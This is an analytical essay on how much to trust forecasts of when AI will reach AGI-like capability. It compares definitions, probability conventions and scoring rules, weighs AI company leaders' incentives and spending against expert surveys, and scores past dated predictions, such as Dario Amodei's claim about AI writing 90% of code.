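# How far to trust forecasts of AI timelines: company leaders, experts, trends and base rates

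## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around these forecasts, which disagree by decades. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a standing panel of AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

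The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly disagreement, but the two dates are also answers to different questions. Knowing how much of the gap this explains would help before judging who is right.

### The targets

AGI loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Nobody has settled what counts as "most", so each forecaster sets a threshold. Anthropic instead described "powerful AI" as having four properties: intellect at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; the ability to use every interface a person has for digital work; the ability to reason through a task alone for hours, days or even weeks; and the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

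The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The experts were forecasting when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists. A system could fit Anthropic's description and still fail this test, for example because it costs too much or because it is excellent at biology but mediocre at settling insurance claims.

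The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used two further targets. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

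The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of these surveys, put full automation 122 years away.

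Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through these hard cases may have pushed their answers later. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. A change of wording that barely alters the meaning moved the answer by 69 years, three times the gap between 2027 and 2050.

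The abbreviation HLMI also has more than one meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used it for *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

The last of the main targets, transformative AI, is defined by its effect, while the others are defined by skills. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often substitute a figure for economic growth, which can change the forecast a great deal. In 2022 the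 Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose entrants included superforecasters, people chosen for proven accuracy on short-term questions. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, but a 2.75% chance that world economic output in some year by then would be more than 15% higher than in any earlier year. Apparently most of them thought AGI could exist without such rapid growth.

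In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave the second outcome a lower probability even though it had twenty more years to happen. The comparison is rough because more people answered the second question than the first.

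The targets can't be ranked from easy to hard in a way that lets a date for one be converted into a date for another. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential timeline model in 2020, pointed out that HLMI is a stronger condition than transformative AI, since machines that complement workers could transform the economy without replacing anyone. Some targets are far narrower than either. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that was mid-2028. Someone could consistently accept both that forecast and the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI, though few people probably do.

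Reviews can also misstate how a forecasting question defines its terms, which is a reason to check the original text. Sarma and colleagues, in a review drafted by language models and checked by people, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the survey's instruction excludes that requirement. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives one of the 2022 tournament's questions the same definition as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, including robotic manipulation. The tournament's text, as Hadshar reproduces it, requires a system that can learn an old Atari game but does not mention robotics.

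Differing definitions probably don't account for the whole gap between Anthropic and the panel. Wording has produced larger gaps than this one, but these two targets are fairly close. Both concern mainly cognitive work, and both demand performance well above the average professional's. If a system with a Nobel laureate's abilities in most fields, able to work unsupervised for weeks, did exist in 2027, it is hard to see why it should take another 23 years to become affordable and master the remaining office jobs. Most of the panel must therefore doubt that such a system will exist by then. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions drive much of the disagreement in the field at large, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

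### Existence, deployment and effect

Two forecasters who agree on a definition can still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and the societal transformation that follows. A capability *exists* when some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

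The lags between stages vary widely. Factories in the United States began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The lag between the first two stages, at least, can also be short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Past lags are therefore weak evidence for the length of the next one, and a forecast of the first stage is not enough to predict the third.

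The targets fall at different points along this line. Anthropic's powerful AI "emerges", which places it at the first stage, existence. The panel's AGI must be commercially available, so it sits at the start of deployment. Transformative AI belongs to the third stage by definition. HLMI and full automation of labour come, if anything, before the first stage, because they are defined by what would be feasible, and a machine can be feasible without anyone having built it. For the survey's separate list of single tasks, Grace and colleagues defined feasible to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

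Reports of forecasts can confuse one stage with another. Semafor's coverage of Anthropic's submission said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected powerful AI to "reach consumers" as early as the following year. The submission had said only that such systems could emerge.

### Medians and conditions

A forecaster who names one year is usually summarizing a probability distribution over years. The distribution gives the chance that the event happens in 2030, in 2031, and so on, with some chance left over that it never happens. Adding up the chances through a given year gives the probability that the event has happened *by* that year. The median is the year when this running total reaches 50%.

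The researchers' forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so newspaper headlines could give either year and be reporting the same forecast. Anthropic's two statements of March 2025 differ in the same way. "Could emerge as soon as" refers to the early end of a distribution and commits the company to rather little. In a post on its website about the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, which reads like a central estimate. Comparing the first wording with a panel's median is misleading because the wording gives an early possible date, not a central estimate.

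The forecast distribution also depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the first produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second within 34. The published date of 2047 combines both, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

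The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. This conditional median excludes futures in which AGI arrives later or never, so it is earlier than the unconditional median. Given arrival before 2100, the experts put 25% on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median halfway between 2050 and 2065, in about 2057 or 2058. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes the panel's forecast sound seven or eight years earlier than it was. This correction is approximate because it assumes an even spread of probability between 2050 and 2065 and multiplies medians from separate questions, which may not come from the same expert.

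HLMI forecasts have their own condition, that science continues without major disruption. No one asked respondents how likely they thought such a disruption was, so these forecasts can't be corrected in the same way.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two standard ways to check a forecaster once outcomes are known. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely will occur. Calibration takes many forecasts to establish, and it is not enough by itself. Someone who answers 50% to every question on a long list, half of which turn out yes, is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which ones would.

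The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities came to what happened. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

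On the one event that happened, the 20% forecaster scored 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 scored by someone who always says 50%. But over ten such events, of which two happen, the 20% forecaster averages (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16, comfortably better than 0.25. A single outcome is therefore not enough to judge whether a forecaster is good.

The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

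(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can reduce. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster's best strategy is to state what they believe. A forecaster who exaggerates for effect gets a worse score on average.

### Five kinds of source, and no score on AGI

Optimism about timelines means expecting AI to arrive sooner or to matter more, whether or not the results are good. A person who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and a catastrophe in 2029 is an optimist in this sense. The literature often uses the word to mean expecting good results instead. For example, Grace and colleagues use "net optimists" for people who think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones.

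Forecasts of AI timelines come from five kinds of source. Leaders of AI companies make confident public statements; they have seen unreleased systems and have a commercial stake in what others believe. Surveys collect probabilities from hundreds or thousands of published AI researchers. Forecasting panels and platforms combine the judgements of people who have trained in forecasting or proved good at it, sometimes alongside those of subject experts. Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity, such as the length of task an AI model can complete, will keep changing at its past rate. Base-rate forecasts start from how often something has happened in a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster judges to be comparable.

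None of the five has a score on AGI itself, because the main targets have no settled outcome yet. Anthropic's window runs to the end of 2027. Even if AGI arrived, there would be only one event to score per definition, which is very weak evidence of whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, as the example of the 20% forecaster shows. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

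Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proven wrong are those that were too early, even if later forecasts are further from the truth. For example, a prediction of AGI by 2025 fails if 2025 ends without it, but a prediction of 2116 can't fail before then unless AGI arrives early. Evidence on accuracy therefore has to come from shorter-term, narrower predictions about AI and from forecasts of other technologies. It is uncertain whether skill at those carries over to forecasting AGI. 80,000 Hours, for example, doubts that a good record on near-term current events is strong evidence of skill at long-range forecasts of something radically new.

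## What AI company leaders say, what they know and what they stand to gain

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the term "powerful AI" in a series of essays since October 2024, so readers can compare his dates. In the first, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though possibly "considerably further out". He presented this as a repeat of the earlier essay, and 2026 had indeed been one to two years away in October 2024. But one to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or the start of 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed regularity that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training, held for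 "only a year or two longer". That moves the window to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

These statements are so hedged that it would be hard to prove any of them wrong. Amodei committed himself further in January, when he gave "a decent chance" to arrival within one or two years and "a very strong chance" to arrival within the next few. That sounds like a central estimate before 2030, but "decent" and "very strong" have no agreed numerical meaning, so nobody can compute a Brier score for his forecast.

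His threshold is also higher than the one in Anthropic's submission to the US government. In the essays, powerful AI must be more skilled than the most capable people at anything a person can do through a computer. The essays also add two conditions to the submission's four: it must run as millions of copies, and each copy must work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A system could therefore meet the submission's description and still fall short of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

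In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In January he had written that AI might be one or two years from building its successors on its own. On 30 November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said that AI still couldn't do this but could become "capable of it in the near future".

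The heads of four other companies have each described a different milestone, and only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attached a probability to a date. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, which is the closest of these statements to a proper forecast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might totally fail. This is a goal, and managers may set goals they expect to miss. Elon Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any single person by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was "now in sight", but gave no year for it.

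Hedges tend to disappear when others retell a statement, so someone who reads only the retelling can mistake a possibility for a prediction. Semafor's summary of the January essay opened by saying that powerful AI "could be two years away", but left out the possibility that it was much further off. Amodei had also written that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continued, "which is not certain". Semafor wrote that, judging by current improvements, AI soon "will be" better. Even careful researchers drop hedges. Sarma and colleagues write that leaders of the top laboratories "place" AGI within the next one to four years, which reads as a best guess.

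### What insiders can see

Company leaders are worth listening to because they use models that the public has not seen. Amodei cites five years of watching progress from inside Anthropic, and his view of how the next few months of models are shaping up. This head start can last months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article about the company, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anyone who judged AI that May by the products on sale was therefore missing one of the strongest systems in existence.

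Leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered, years before it comes into use. Amodei's figure of millions of copies, for example, matches the size of the computer clusters he expected by about 2027.

Seeing a model four months early helps a lot in forecasting next year's models but very little in forecasting 2040. The dispute between Anthropic and the expert panel covers 23 years, so early access can't settle it unless the model provides evidence about the *rate* of progress. This is why the claims about self-improvement matter so much. In January Amodei wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work on its next systems. Outsiders had to take his word for it until METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began an independent assessment of the company. According to Reuters, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice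 as fast with help from AI.

METR's finding supports Amodei on a point where he had private information and an obvious interest. But with a constant twofold speed-up, twenty years of work would still take ten. Powerful AI could arrive in a year or two only if the speed-up keeps growing or little work remains. An insider has better evidence about whether the speed-up will keep growing than about how much work is left, which nobody has measured.

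Leaders can also point to an early prediction that has held up. Amodei expected more computing power to keep producing better models, and so far it has. He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, and Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, credits him with pioneering GPT-3, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT grew out of. This record deserves some weight, but less than it first seems to, because people who pursued other approaches to AI do not run the leading companies today. The public therefore hears mostly from those whose approach succeeded, whether through insight or luck.

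People do not learn how uncertain to be about a business just by knowing it from the inside. The best evidence on executives as a class is *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey. Over ten years, they asked finance chiefs at American companies to forecast the S&P 500's return over the following year. Each gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, 80% of returns would have landed between the two figures, but only 36% did across more than 13,300 forecasts.

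If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the right value, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. The executives who were most overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms' prospects, and their firms tended to invest and borrow more.

The study is a limited guide to AI. Thousands of people were forecasting the same few dozen returns, in a decade that included the 2008 crash, so the effective sample is much smaller than 13,300. Share prices are also very hard to predict, and the study surveyed finance chiefs rather than founders. Most importantly, it is about the width of ranges, so it is no evidence that executives expect new technology too early. But it is a reason to treat a range such as "one to two years" as too narrow at both ends, even when the speaker is honest and well informed.

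### Money, recruits and founders who already believed

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The buyers were paying mainly for models that did not exist yet. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the preceding quarter, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Such a company is worth far more if much better models are coming soon than if progress is about to level off, so its leaders gain when others believe in short timelines.

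Beliefs about AI also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this, so that those companies will copy the practice. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years also has a strong reason to work at a company building it, and an employer who publicly predicts this will attract such people.

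Competitors and officials see another motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit one's own company, here by frightening governments into adopting ones that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but disagreed with it. Drawing on many years of judging corporate claims, he thought Clark and Amodei were in substance "not faking it" and that the two sides differed over the nature of the technology.

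He is probably right, but sincerity does not remove the bias, because people who expect AI to improve quickly are more likely to found AI companies. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because the progress he had seen convinced him that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. Someone equally clever who thought then that AI would remain mediocre for fifty years would have stayed in biology. Amodei told Big Technology that he was "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve.

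Agreement between Amodei, Altman and Hassabis that AGI is near is much weaker evidence than agreement between three people picked at random from the field, because people who already believe AGI is near are more likely to start companies to build it. If only one competent researcher in twenty believed this, and only those researchers started such companies, every founder would believe AGI was near, whether or not it was. What the three have learned since founding their companies is more informative than the belief they started with, but they have interpreted what they learned in light of that belief, which most of their colleagues share.

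### Warnings that cost money

Several of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 don't fit a simple account of incentives, in which leaders promise AI soon because doing so brings in money. Leaders with that motive should avoid anything that loses revenue or alarms customers, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

Anthropic also refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said in February he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases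 or buy elsewhere. The refusal has little to do with timelines, but it shows that the company will sometimes turn down money on principle.

In September Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

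The usual reply is that these warnings also serve as advertising, because a technology that could endanger humanity must be very powerful, and investors will pay for powerful technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals for regulation would draw this charge. After the September essay, Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people were interpreting it, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

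The prospectus is a natural test of this reply, because its readers were deciding whether to buy shares. In a risk section that Nolan puts at about 94 pages, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section's length shows little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have a legal reason to, since investors can sue over a risk that was left out.

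The filing's tone may be more revealing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from a close reading that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, this counts against the advertising theory, because a company that thought danger sold shares would presumably have stressed it to investors. However, cautious lawyers could have produced the same tone.

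Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but that doesn't prove that caution pays. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote.

It is unclear how much the company gave up by slowing down. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date, and that new products kept arriving on schedule. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, according to UA.News. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, calls the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. The wait is also far shorter than the 60 to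 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company.

Still, the delay probably happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way. A six-week delay has a modest but real cost for a company that earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

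A company gives up even less by calling on the *whole industry* to slow down, and could profit from it, because the leading companies keep their lead if everyone slows together. This may be part of why Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the September essay. Musk's support was also limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

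The costs that Anthropic accepted alone are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the costs it proposed for everyone. They make it hard to argue that Amodei privately expects AI to stall. They don't make his dates more accurate, since he is still a founder who believed from the start. Shareholders are also in a poor position to correct him if he is overconfident, because a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

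The calls to slow down also make the forecasts harder to judge. Amodei hopes that slowing will gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If companies follow his advice, powerful AI could arrive later than he predicted even if he judged the technology correctly.

### Capital spending as a signal

Some people who distrust leaders' statements put more trust in their spending. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and that including cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double the total. Anthropic must pay most of this whatever happens to its business, so its leaders plainly believe what they say about growth.

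However, the leaders who make the forecasts also decide the spending, so the spending is not independent evidence for the forecasts. If Amodei is too confident about AI, he will both write confident essays and sign large contracts, and the contracts will seem to confirm the essays even though both reflect the same opinion.

Other companies' spending adds less evidence than one would expect, because the companies' finances are so entangled. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI on terms running into 2029. Amazon and SpaceXAI can therefore build data centres based on Anthropic's expectations about AGI without forming their own.

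A large investment doesn't imply a high probability either. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, and will earn $600 billion if powerful AI arrives during its lifetime and $60 billion if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general. The project breaks even when

600*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 100,

which gives a probability *p* of about 7%. A company could build it while thinking that powerful AI would most likely *not* arrive in time. Fear of losing to a competitor would lower the bar further.

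Amodei described the opposite pressure in December 2025. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* reports that he said AI companies must order computing capacity years in advance. If they order too little they can't serve their customers, and if they order too much they may go bankrupt. He therefore planned for the lower end of his expectations, and accused unnamed competitors of taking unwise risks. A month later he published the essay in which he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. The two positions are compatible, since a prudent manager protects the company against being wrong, but they show why a company's spending isn't a reliable guide to when its leader expects AGI. A company may spend less or more than its leader's forecast would suggest.

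Someone who expected AI to become a very large software business and nothing more could also have agreed to much of the spending. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and then, according to thezvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or about $67 billion a year. The *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, puts the company's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year if the payments were evenly spread. The payments won't be even, and Anthropic has other costs, so it needs to keep growing, but it doesn't need a country of geniuses to pay its bills.

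Outside investors are more independent of the leaders and seem to respond mainly to revenue. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Between those dates, Amodei announced that AI was advancing drastically faster.

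## How dated predictions by leaders and sceptics turned out

Nobody can yet score AI leaders' forecasts of AGI, but the leaders and their critics have made many narrower predictions whose dates have passed. We can check these whatever the speaker's motives were. Checking them takes some care because people often remember a bolder prediction than the speaker made.

### The scoring rule

Scoring a prediction fairly requires its exact words, the deadline, the threshold for success, the outcome, and the direction of any error. A prediction is too early if the event had not happened by the deadline, and too late if the event happened sooner than predicted. For a range such as "three to six months", the deadline is the later end. If the event happens after the deadline, the prediction is still a miss, though the length of the delay is informative. A prediction that something will "probably" happen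 can fail because it implies a chance above 50%, but a prediction that something "may" happen is too vague to score.

Even the most famous quotations need checking. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation, so it is a poor test of his judgement. His 1967 textbook is safer evidence. In it, he expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation. The best-known line from Herbert Simon, another founder, is better sourced. *Timeline of AI timelines* traces it, through a 1993 history of the field, to page 96 of a book Simon published in 1965.

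Two collections cover more recent outcomes. The researcher Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), on the website Keenable, lists 44 statements by 30 people. The table applies the rule to thirteen predictions, some famous and some obscure.

| Who, when and where | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
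|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, book, 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | No machine can do this yet | Missed, too early |
| Marvin Minsky, textbook, 1967 | Problem of creating AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Unsolved in 1997 | Missed, too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto conference, November 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists within five years | November 2021 | Software read some scans well; hospitals still needed radiologists | Missed, too early |
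| Elon Musk, Tesla investor event, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road the next year | End of 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service | Missed, too early |
| Elon Musk, social media post, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | End of 2025 | AI beat people at many tasks and failed at others; jessicata scores it mostly false | Missed, too early |
| Sam Altman, blog post, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread; the effect on output was unclear | Too hedged to score |
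| Mark Zuckerberg, podcast, January 2025 | AI that works as a mid-level engineer, "probably" in 2025 | End of 2025 | In July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected | Missed, too early |
| Dario Amodei, public talk, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 | Missed, too early |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Tasks of at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate | Met |
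| OpenAI, announcement, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met, by its own measurements | Met, on the company's word |
| Anthropic, website, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not so far | Open |
| Gary Marcus, list of predictions, 2025 | No AI system solves more than four tasks on an agreed list | End of 2025 | jessicata scores it correct | Met |
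| Yann LeCun, Davos, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible builds AI systems around today's language models | January 2030 | Companies still do | Open |

Whether Hinton's forecast about radiologists was right depends on what it is taken to cover. Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told his audience that people should stop training radiologists. He added that his forecast might take ten years rather than five to come true, and even that longer deadline ran out in November 2026. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about timing but not about direction. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, so software could do it as well as he predicted while hospitals still needed as many radiologists as ever.

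Six of the 44 misses Keenable counted are Musk's, including a coast-to-coast autonomous drive he promised for 2017. He has also repeatedly changed his forecast of when AI will surpass people. In 2020 he expected "vastly smarter" AI within five years. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, he told Jack Dorsey in May 2022 that AGI would come by 2029, and in November 2023 he gave AI three years to surpass the smartest human. In 2025 he thought superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Someone who names this many dates will probably get one right, which would be poor evidence of skill.

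### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code is the best recent test of a leader's short-term judgement, because it was specific and Anthropic later published a figure to compare it with. On 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure.

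Three days later, a photo caption in Preston Fore's *Fortune* article, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), dropped the "may" from Amodei's twelve-month claim and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. His original twelve-month claim was too hedged to score, but his three-to-six-month claim was specific enough to be proved wrong.

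Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. In autumn 2025 reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but Keenable cites later public estimates of 25% to 30% at major companies. The true share would have to be three times these figures for the claim to be right.

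A more generous reading limits the claim to Anthropic, where staff have easy access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, read it this way in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

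Greenblatt, who had also spoken privately to employees, thought that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into the shared codebase. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts counted too, but few people would understand the claim that way. A month earlier Amodei had put the share at "70, 80, 90%", which left open whether the prediction had come true.

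In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. They consider the figure conservative because the company's tracking system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The true share may therefore have passed 90% by May, but the published figure doesn't establish that.

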